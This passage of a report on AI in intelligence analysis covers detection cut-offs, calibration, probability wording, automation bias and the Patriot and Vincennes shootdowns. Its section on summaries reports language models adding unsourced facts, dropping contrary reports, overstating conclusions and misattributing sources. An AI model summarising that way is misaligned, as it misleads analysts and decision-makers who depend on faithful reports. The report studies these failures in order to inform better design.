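The looser cut-off finds nine more relevant items but adds about 90,000 false alarms, or 10,000 for each extra item. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a relevant item. An item exactly at the original cut-off has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being relevant, so that cut-off makes sense if missing a relevant item is about 1,500 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one. The stricter cut-off implies a ratio of about 100, and the looser one about 66,000. Whoever sets the cut-off, who may well be an engineer, makes a decision about risk by choosing one of these ratios, knowingly or not, before any analyst sees the list.

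The trade-off in the National Physical Laboratory's face-matching tests has a similar shape:

| Minimum similarity score | Correct person missed, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | False match returned, per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.85 is well worth the extra false matches, but lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds only three more people per 1,000 searches and more than doubles the number of false matches.

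Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes how British police chiefs fought over this setting. After learning in September 2024 that the software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher cut-off. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Those percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, even the strictest cut-off kept 92% of the correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But blurred pictures from real cases probably get lower scores, so the police may have lost more good leads than the laboratory figures suggest.

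### Limited time and fallible reviewers

The example so far assumes that somebody reads everything above the cut-off. At two minutes an item, 10,089 items would take 336 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. Ten analysts could read 2,400 in a day. When time is this short, good ranking helps a great deal. Given the same bell curves, analysts who started at the top of the ranked list would reach about 78 of the 100 relevant items, compared with about 21 if they read the flagged items in random order.

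Staffing sets the real cut-off. The analysts read the first 2,400 items and leave the rest unread because they run out of time, not because the system was designed to stop there. If intake doubled and the agency hired nobody, the analysts would reach only 71% of the relevant items, even though the software worked as well as before.

Aljumaily and colleagues built a mathematical model of cyber-alert triage to study how reviewers' mistakes combine with the machine's. In their main case, the detectors flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts confirm 90% of the true alerts they review and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. The system acts automatically on any alert that nobody reviews. When analysts go from reviewing 12% of alerts to reviewing all of them, the share of harmless events that lead to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks that lead to action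 also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts wrongly dismiss a tenth of the true alerts.

Aljumaily and colleagues assume that 2% of events are attacks. At that rate, reviewing all of 10,000 events would prevent more than 1,100 mistaken responses but let through 17 more attacks than reviewing none. They conclude that the best amount of review is between none and all. Their detection formula alone doesn't support this conclusion, because detection is highest with no review. An intermediate amount can be best only if someone also weighs false alarms, missed attacks and analysts' time against each other.

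This model describes another field, and its numbers are illustrative. Detection falls with more review only because the system acts on unreviewed alerts. In an intelligence agency, a picture that nobody reviews usually stays in the database. If unreviewed alerts count as lost in the same formula, detection rises with review, from about 11% when analysts review a random 12% of alerts to 88.5% when they review all of them.

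The way errors multiply does carry over. The model's 0.885 is 0.984 × 0.90. If the same reviewers read all 10,089 flagged items in the million-item example, they would confirm 81 of the 90 relevant ones and about 500 of the false alarms. Although they would judge about 95% of the irrelevant items correctly, 86% of the items they passed on would be irrelevant. They would never see the ten relevant items below the cut-off.

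### Why missed items stay hidden

A real agency wouldn't know that there were ten. If an analyst read 1,000 unflagged items picked at random, the chance of finding even one relevant item would be about 1%, so auditing the discards takes more planning than that. Checking the flagged items is far easier, because there are few of them and someone is reading them anyway, but that check measures precision, not how many relevant items the system missed. In Farahat's LinkedIn data, the model appeared to have flagged about 300 postings wrongly, but most of those turned out to be remote jobs. An inspector who looked only at the flagged postings would have judged the system excellent, even though it missed more than half of the remote jobs.

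Retraining can make a detector's misses permanent. Suppose that ten of the agency's 100 relevant pictures show field hospitals under trees, and that the detector misses all ten and finds the other 90. Analysts confirm the 90 and reject the false alarms, and the developers train the next version on those verdicts. The new version gets better at telling tanks from barns but learns nothing about hospitals under trees, because no analyst has labelled one. Anyone judging the detector by the reviewed pictures alone would count 90 relevant items found out of 90 and would not notice the ten misses.

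*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a working system at the social network Pinterest, where a model decides which doubtful posts need a human reviewer. Reviewers see the posts that the model sends them, but only a sample of the rest. The team warns that retraining the model on whatever has been reviewed can "amplify blind spots instead of fixing them". Only the sample made it possible to estimate how much the model missed. By counting each sampled post as many unchecked ones, the team estimated that the model missed 13% of the low-quality posts while passing 42% of all the doubtful ones without review.

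Missed items can also differ systematically from the ones the machine catches. The remote jobs that Farahat's model missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught, because better-paid jobs tended to have longer postings. As a result, anyone using the model's labels would have underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. When Farahat replaced the actual misses with the same number of randomly chosen ones, about two-thirds of that error disappeared. Collecting more postings didn't help, because the model kept missing the same kind.

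An analyst who judges an army's readiness from intercepted messages could make the same mistake. If disciplined units use fewer of the words that the software looks for, it will screen out their messages more often, and the army will look less prepared than it is. Reading ten times as many messages would make the analyst more confident without correcting the error.

### When conditions change

A detector's error rates hold only for conditions like those of its test. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of landmine detectors on pictures of replica mines lying on the ground in Italy. They tested them on new pictures from Italy and on pictures from the United States, where the landscape, camera angle and look of the mines were different. All 35 did worse on the US pictures. The three below show how the declines differed.

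| Detector | Mines found in Italy | Mines found in the US | Precision in Italy | Precision in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small, the best in Italy | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| RF-DETR-Large, the best in the US | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |

The last row is the most worrying because that detector missed nearly two-thirds of the mines in America, yet someone who judged it by what it flagged would have thought it worked better there.

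A detector learns whatever separates mines from their surroundings in its training pictures, which can include the local soil and light. In a new place, the same mine may score lower and fall below a cut-off chosen for the original location. Lowering the cut-off would recover some mines, but probably not enough. The detector in the first row fell from 0.908 to 0.470 on a measure that covers the whole range of cut-offs, so it had also become worse at ranking mines above stones and shadows.

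The experiment covers two types of mine and one change of country, so the size of the drop may not apply elsewhere. Some of the drop in earlier tests came from mislabelled data. Lekhak and colleagues found that the original dataset had swapped the labels of the two mine types in the American pictures. Correcting the labels raised the scores of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points, but the losses were still large. Detectors for aerial and satellite pictures also lose accuracy in new regions, and *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) adds that researchers can't systematically diagnose the causes with existing tests.

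The software can also make mistakes because the world has changed since it was trained. An army may get new vehicles, its soldiers may adopt new slang, or snow may cover the roads. This can happen without an adversary trying to fool the software, though one who tries can make the problem much worse. Tests often hide the problem. Ndichu and colleagues cite research showing that developers overstate performance when they ignore the order of events, because they may then train the software on later examples and test it on earlier ones.

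Rare, new events are the most likely to fall below the cut-off. The software has few or no examples to learn from, and a score based on past decisions provides no basis for ranking such events highly. Overall test results barely show the failure. If a new type of event accounts for one relevant item in 100, missing it every time lowers the detection rate by only one percentage point. Testing on that type alone doesn't help much when examples are scarce. A detector that finds all five known cases could still have a true detection rate of only about 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

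Developers can instead build software that learns what is normal and flags whatever departs from it, which requires no examples of the event. But as Ndichu and colleagues point out, such software can't distinguish a new threat from something new and harmless. Armies often do unusual things, even in peacetime, so most of the flagged pictures would show nothing of interest. Somebody would have to choose a cut-off for those too.

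## What reaches the analyst's screen and what is lost on the way

An item that scores above the cut-off can still lose much of its context before an analyst reads it. A satellite picture comes with a date, a camera angle and a record of what the software did to it, but the analyst may see only a yellow box and a score of 0.87. Screens are small and analysts have little time, so the interface's designers make a second selection, choosing which facts about each item to show.

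### What a decider needs with each item

Suppose the software in the invented river case finds bridging trucks near the border. A commander needs to know more than the trucks' location before acting.

| What the decider needs | In the river case | How the interface can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A satellite picture, or an agent repeating a rumour | The map shows the same truck icon for both |
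| Date of collection | The satellite took the picture on Tuesday | The alert carries Friday's date, when the software processed the picture |
| Confidence | The objects are very probably bridging trucks, but their purpose is much less certain | One score appears beside the whole finding |
| Rival readings | An attack, a flood exercise or a show of force | A summary paragraph gives only the likeliest |
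| Extent of the search | The software checked the depot and the main road, but cloud hid the east bank | Alerts appear only where the software found something |

The last loss, and the hardest to notice, is the record of where the software searched. An empty patch of map looks the same whether the software searched it and found nothing or never searched it. Designers could shade the searched areas, but shading also takes up room, and areas searched in bad weather would need a second layer.

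People also drop such details when no machine is involved. The official Butler Review found in 2004 that several key judgements by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee before the 2003 invasion of Iraq did not reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) traces today's British standards for analysis back to that review. The study, which the Alan Turing Institute carried out for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, is about how the limits of findings from AI could be lost in the same way.

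### Tracing a claim to its source

Suppose a villager sees some trucks and tells both an agent and a local reporter. The agent files a report, the newspaper prints a story, and an allied service passes on a summary of that story. The analyst has three reports of one sighting. If the interface doesn't show that they share an origin, they look like independent confirmation.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes deepCOM, a German prototype that picks out place names in reports and can plot them as a heat map. The map helps analysts locate events quickly. But if forty newspapers reprint one agency story, a map that counts mentions will show a hot spot where there was a single event.

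In a study described in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022), an analyst raised the problem of duplicate reports. The team had built CISpaces, a tool in which analysts draw their reasoning as a diagram of claims and evidence, with links to show what supports or contradicts what. The software works out which claims can together form a plausible explanation. It also records who produced each piece of information, when and how, and analysts can use that record to argue against a claim.

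Six expert analysts from Britain and the United States watched a ten-minute video of the tool, then answered 35 multiple-choice questions and 17 open ones. They mostly agreed that the tool would improve their work. All six wanted the provenance records, provided that nobody could edit them and that they appeared only on request. The analysts were less sure that the tool would make them faster, and one said that building the diagrams would increase the time required "tenfold".

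When the team asked what makes an analysis robust, one analyst cited the amount of data and the analyst's experience, and another cited a large amount of information. Duplicate reports would make an analysis look more robust by either standard. The first analyst was the one who had warned about duplicates, so knowing about the problem doesn't guarantee that an analyst will allow for it.

The analysts gave opinions about a demonstration and didn't solve a problem with the tool, so their answers can't show whether it makes analysis more accurate. Toniolo and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find out what would make analysts adopt the tool. According to the model, better output made the tool seem slightly less useful. They attributed such odd results to the small sample. The comments about provenance and time are more useful than the scores, because they describe problems that the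 analysts already had.

Some provenance is lost before data reaches the analyst's screen. Dstl warns that people who "clean" data without knowing where it came from can remove its meaning. Its example is crime records, which depend partly on whether an officer records an offence or gives a verbal warning. In the river case, a program that deletes repeated messages as duplicates might hide the fact that a headquarters sent the same order five times. The screen also can't show an item's date if nobody stored it. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of the Air Force, call for carefully built datasets with the right metadata, the labels that record things such as an item's source and date.

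### When 80% means 60%

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of findings that prove correct. Suppose software marks 100 items as 80% likely to show military vehicles, and analysts later establish that 60 of them do. The software is overconfident, because 40 of its findings are wrong and a reader would have expected about 20. A commander who acts only on findings rated above 75% would have acted on all 100, although the real chance was 60%.

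Developers could correct the display by replacing 80% with 60%, but an average can hide large differences between types of terrain. Perhaps 50 of the pictures showed open ground and the machine was right about 45 of them, while the other 50 showed forest and it was right about only 15. A score of 60% would then be much too low for open ground, where the true rate is 90%, and much too high for forest, where it is 30%.

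Good calibration isn't enough to make software useful. If 1% of pictures show military vehicles, a program that gives every picture a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide which pictures to open.

Many scores aren't probabilities. In the British police's face-matching software, a similarity of 0.80 is the program's measure of how alike two faces are. It doesn't mean the match has an 80% chance of being right, because that chance also depends on whether the person is in the database. A reader who sees "0.80" beside a face and "0.80" beside a ship could easily take them for the same kind of number.

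Even a well-calibrated score can be wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose half of the pictures in the test set showed military vehicles, and items marked 80% were right 80% of the time. The odds were 1 to 1 before the software scored a picture and 4 to 1 afterwards, so a score of 80% multiplied the odds by four. If the agency then uses the software in a quiet region where only one picture in ten shows military vehicles, the starting odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%, but the screen still shows 80%.

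To discover any of this, an agency has to compare old scores with what turned out to be true, and it needs many cases. If software scores 100 items at 80% and only 60 prove right, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. If six of ten prove right, bad luck is plausible, because perfectly calibrated software would do that badly about one time in eight. Analysts can often check the answer for tanks and ships, but they may never learn it for a foreign government's intentions. Dstl points out that they also rarely find out what would have happened if their own side had acted differently.

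### Likelihood in words

Analysts usually express probability in words. In 1951, an American estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write it, meant odds of about 65–35 in favour. The colleagues who had agreed on the phrase gave him odds ranging from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against, according to Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

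Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American intelligence analysis, now ties each phrase expressing likelihood to a range of probabilities. Britain has its own version, the Probability Yardstick.

| American phrase | Range | British phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
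| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The two scales are similar but not interchangeable. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and the British phrase sounds much more alarming.

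Words are less precise than scores. In American judgements, a rise from 56% to 79% stays within "likely", while a rise from 79% to 81% changes the word to "very likely". But the extra precision helps only if the score is accurate. If software gives 78% when the true probability is 60%, the score is wrong but still translates to the right word, "likely". A score of 85% would produce the wrong word too.

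The directive also separates likelihood, the chance of the event, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. In the scale that Nitzl and colleagues gave their participants, high confidence requires good information from several kinds of collection, while moderate confidence covers evidence that is credible but uncorroborated. Two analysts could both put the chance of an attack at 60%, one after reading a dozen good reports and the other after hearing from a single agent. One new report would barely move the first estimate but could overturn the second. To prevent confusion, the directive tells analysts not to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. When software displays only one score per item, the reader can't separate the two.

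Hughes and colleagues describe how technical detail is reduced on its way to a minister. An analyst might start with a model's error rates at several cut-offs and the origin of its training data. The study proposes that the analyst reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence", which helps the analyst choose a phrase from the Yardstick. The final report follows the usual British format, so a minister doesn't have to learn a new one.

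A single rating can't serve both positive and negative findings. A reader who is told that there are field hospitals at the border needs to know the detector's precision, while a reader who is told that there are none needs to know its detection rate. One of the landmine detectors that Lekhak and colleagues tested was rarely wrong about what it flagged in the United States but missed most of the mines, so it deserved high confidence when it found a mine and very little when it found none. An analyst who knows this can word the two findings differently, but only if both figures are still available when writing the report.

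### Combining scores from several systems

Suppose two well-calibrated systems each give an 80% chance that the trucks carry bridging equipment, in a place where such trucks are as common as ordinary ones. If one system used a picture and the other an independent intercept, each result multiplies the odds by four. Together they raise even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both systems used the same picture and reasoned the same way, the second result adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. Software that averages the two scores shows 80% in both cases, so whoever designs the combined score has to know where each score came from.

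Averaging also makes little sense when the scores measure different things, such as the similarity of two faces and the probability that an object is a ship. A label such as "0.80, three systems agree" may look well supported even if the 0.80 has no clear meaning.

Errors also build up when models are chained. Suppose one model detects a truck, a second identifies it as a bridging truck, and a third matches it to a particular brigade. If each step is right 90% of the time given that the earlier steps were right, the whole statement is right 73% of the time, but an interface that shows only the last score displays 90%. Hughes and colleagues warn about this buildup and about feedback loops in which a biased model influences what an agency collects next. The new data then resembles the model's predictions, and the model's confidence scores rise without any gain in accuracy.

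### What a summary does to its sources

Suppose the analyst in the river case gives a language model three reports to summarise. An agent has heard from a cousin in the engineers that the unit is preparing for "the real thing". An intercept shows a quartermaster ordering four days of fuel. A local newspaper has announced that the yearly flood exercise begins on Monday. The model writes one sentence: "Reporting indicates that the army is moving bridging equipment for its annual exercise, as it did last year."

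The sentence is easy to read and may be true, but it presents the newspaper's explanation as the general view and leaves out both the agent's contrary report and the fuel order. It also adds "as it did last year", which isn't in any of the three reports. The model may have learned this in training or made it up, and the analyst can't tell which from the sentence.

Nitzl and colleagues found a mild form of this in deepCOM. Its summariser turned each paragraph into one sentence, mostly by dropping parts of sentences, and cut reports to between a third and a half of their length. The summariser generally worked very well, but in tests with other settings it added too much "world knowledge" from the model's training. Even a correct addition does harm, because if a model inserts the same well-known fact into summaries of five different articles, five sources appear to confirm it.

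Larger studies exist in other fields. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the study supported, such as "the drug helps patients" where the original said "the drug helped these patients". Three of the models overstated results this way in 26% to 73% of cases, and most of the ten did so even when told to be accurate. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries by people. Intelligence reports depend on similar limiting details, such as "one battalion" or "as of Tuesday".

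Citations can also be unreliable. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers, major inaccuracies in 20%, and at least one significant problem in 45%.

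Those rates are for 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The assistants also had to find their own material, whereas an agency can restrict a model to a fixed set of reports. Neither study used intelligence reports, so the kinds of error are a better guide than the percentages.

Summaries can still be useful, since an analyst who is short of time may otherwise read nothing. In their experiment, Nitzl and colleagues randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without deepCOM's AI search, summaries and automatic labels. Participants had 50 news articles on the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, which killed at least 86 people in April 2017. Western governments blamed a Syrian government air strike, while Syria, Russia and Iran maintained that conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of poison gas. Participants answered a military leader's questions, citing at least one source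 for each answer, and then judged how likely various statements were.

Under time pressure, the group with the AI functions produced better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. This is some of the most direct evidence that such tools help with analysis itself. It doesn't show that the summaries were responsible, because the group also had a better search function. The test particularly favored that function because the team had chosen articles that all contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", although a third of them had nothing to do with the attack. The most obvious keywords therefore couldn't separate the useful articles from the rest. One member of the team works for the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

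The participants who had the AI functions gave better answers than the others but were no more confident in their sources. That may be appropriate, since the tool helped them find and digest articles but did not make a Syrian or an American newspaper more reliable.

Machines may also draft the report. In the future system the National Academies describe, the analyst picks a working hypothesis and the software prepares a draft for review. The software also looks for supporting and conflicting evidence, but only for the hypotheses that analysts have rated highest. A reader of the draft could wrongly conclude that a search for evidence on the lower-rated hypotheses found nothing, when nobody had searched.

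### How much detail to show

Restoring every missing detail would overload the reader. The Turing Institute consulted analysts and others for *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, a December 2022 report by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta. According to UKAuthority, the report found that technical explanations of machine learning tended to concentrate on the mathematics. That may suit a data scientist, but analysts and oversight bodies need a different kind of explanation. The report recommended fitting explanations to the reader's expertise, agreeing on standard terms, and having analysts help test both the models and their interfaces.

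Hughes and colleagues put the question to the people who receive the finished reports. They interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election. The evidence in the exercise included invented output from a machine-learning classifier.

The interviewees generally thought that a finished report seldom needed to say more than that AI had played a part, since the analyst was responsible for accounting for AI's errors. One said that a report had "gone wrong" if reading it took any skill. Another concern was that details about a tool might lead officials to give it too much weight. But the officials in the exercise examined the AI findings much more closely than they would usually examine other intelligence. They wanted confirmation from sources that a person could interpret,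 and some asked how the developers had trained and tested the model. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause, and would have used it to start an investigation but not, by itself, to justify drastic action.

Technical detail also meant that officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The study recommends an assessment that anyone can read, a technical annex for those who ask, and an optional expert briefing just before a major decision. This seems sensible for a minister with ten minutes to read. But people have to know what to ask for, so a warning that could reverse the conclusion belongs in the assessment itself.

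The exercise shows what officials asked for when they knew researchers were watching. It didn't test whether the extra information led them to better decisions.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Experiments only partly support the hope designers often have that showing people a machine's confidence or reasons will lead them to rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

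Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict whether someone's income was above $50,000, with advice from a model. When people could see the model's confidence, they followed its advice more often when confidence was high and less often when it was low, but their final answers were not more accurate. They knew when to doubt the model but had little knowledge of their own to correct it. Explanations of individual predictions did not noticeably help them judge when to trust the model.

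Explaining a machine's answers can lead to automation bias, which is relying on its output more than its accuracy warrants. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were for tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. People and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations didn't add to this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

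Language models have the same problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A smooth explanation of a wrong answer gives people neither sources to check nor a contradiction to warn them.

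The participants in these experiments weren't intelligence analysts, and the tasks had known answers. Analysts have more training in doubting what they read, tend to check a machine's answer against other sources, and may know enough about an army to correct a model's mistake. Dstl found that analysts trust a system less when it doesn't show how it reached its answer, which slows them down. A good explanation could save them time even if it didn't improve the average judgement. But a design team that measures only trust would count the explanations in the two later experiments as a success.

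Explanations also cover only what the machine found. Software can highlight the pontoons that led it to label a truck as a bridging truck, and the analyst can check them in seconds, but it can't highlight a field hospital it never detected. To suspect such a miss, the analyst has to know something about the system in general. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) proposes that analysts learn to ask what questions a tool can answer, whether its training data resembles the data at hand, and what its output represents. Warren and colleagues argue similarly that analysts who understand the limits of a system's training data can anticipate its errors. In the river case, an analyst who knew that every hospital in the training pictures stood in an open field would doubt a result of "no field hospitals" and ask someone to look under the trees.

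## How people respond to machine advice

Analysts can trust a machine's output too much or too little. Too much trust, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as when an analyst in the river case reports a missile launcher because the software drew a yellow box around a barn. An error of omission is missing something because the machine raised no alert, as when the analyst reports that there are no field hospitals because the software flagged none. Too little trust, called algorithm aversion, leads analysts to reject advice that is correct, or at least better than their own judgement.

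### Attention and experience

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) observed two kinds of error in one experiment. Students watched gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed about 3% of the same events. The gauges showed every event correctly, so the students with the aid had stopped looking for information that was available to them. They also followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

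People stop checking a machine's answers partly because checking takes time. If a machine is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes five minutes, an analyst has to spend more than eight hours, on average, to find one error. A busy analyst may reasonably spend those hours on something else. Skipping the checks becomes automation bias when the machine is less accurate than the analyst believes, or when a single error could do so much harm that eight hours of checking would be worthwhile.

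Good performance can therefore make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

People often become averse to an algorithm after they see it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between a human's forecasts and an algorithm's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human.

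The same system can produce both reactions. In the million-item example, analysts would read 111 false alarms for each relevant item and might start dismissing alerts unread. But if they spot-checked the unflagged items, they would almost never find a miss. They could end up distrusting the alerts while assuming that the unflagged items, which include the ten relevant ones the system missed, are safe to ignore.

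### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and can fire missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on the system in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the system's use against Iraqi missiles in 1991 left the Army complacent about automatic mode. The Army then reduced the crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper.

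During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 22 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, after wrongly identifying it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to The Register (2004), the British defence ministry's report blamed a failure linked to the aircraft's identification system and criticised the American troops' inexperience and heavy reliance on technology.

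Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the system fired. The system still shot down a US Navy F-18. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired, and the missile's own seeker found the F-18.

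The Tornado case is the clearer example of an error of commission. In the F-18 case, people also believed a false track, but the fatal step was misunderstanding what the system would do next. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's CSET, adds that in some of the incidents an operator had confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode, so requiring a person's approval did not prevent the error.

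The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and used a largely automatic protocol. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries made two fatal, mistaken shootdowns. That is 0.005% of sorties, but 18% of the 11 targets the batteries engaged, a share the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. This is the same base-rate problem as in the million-item example, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

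The batteries also engaged all nine missiles, and none did any damage, so turning off the automation would have had a drawback too. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Fitts and colleagues had described this weakness in human vigilance in 1951. Hawley concluded that people are very poor at supervising such a system and that, with an inadequately trained crew, it is in effect fully automatic.

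### The *Vincennes*

Researchers often cite the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* as the opposite example, in which a crew rejected correct output. On 3 July 1988, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner crossing the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system combined radar tracks with other data and displayed them to the crew.

The system's recordings show that the airliner was climbing throughout and had reached nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). But crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and several later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The console in front of the officer who advised the captain on air threats displayed the correct altitude, but the officer relied on what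 colleagues were calling out.

The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The large screens in the command centre couldn't show altitude in real time. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. Medical experts who assisted the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are convinced that an attack is under way reject information that doesn't fit. Investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of information.

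Later accounts simplify the case in contradictory ways. CSET and Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, writes that Aegis identified it as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much. The official report supports neither version, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types. An operator announced an F-14 after seeing an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, and it never appeared in the main system's data for the flight.

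The crew believed one stray reading from a machine and ignored a steady series of correct ones. Nothing in the report suggests they distrusted Aegis. They were overloaded and already sure of what was happening, so they either didn't check the altitude or misread it. The case shows how correct output can go unused, but it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion as an attitude.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. But Crowe suggested looking at ways for the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

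CSET contrasts the Army, which organised Patriot crews to trust the machine, with the Navy, which trained Aegis crews to make identifications themselves. Both approaches ended in deaths, and the cases are too few and their circumstances too different to show which is safer.

### An experiment in nine countries

Accidents also can't show how often people misuse machine advice, because nobody investigates the days when nothing goes wrong. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

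Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the teammate either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in training, but the researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong regardless of the description. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

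Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% among those moderately familiar with it, and 22% among those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People who got every practice picture wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

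The curve counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so it measures willingness to switch rather than automation bias. During practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to listen to a teammate. Another result supports the idea that knowledge helps. Among people with low practice scores, the share of AI-prompted switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

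### The West Point experiment

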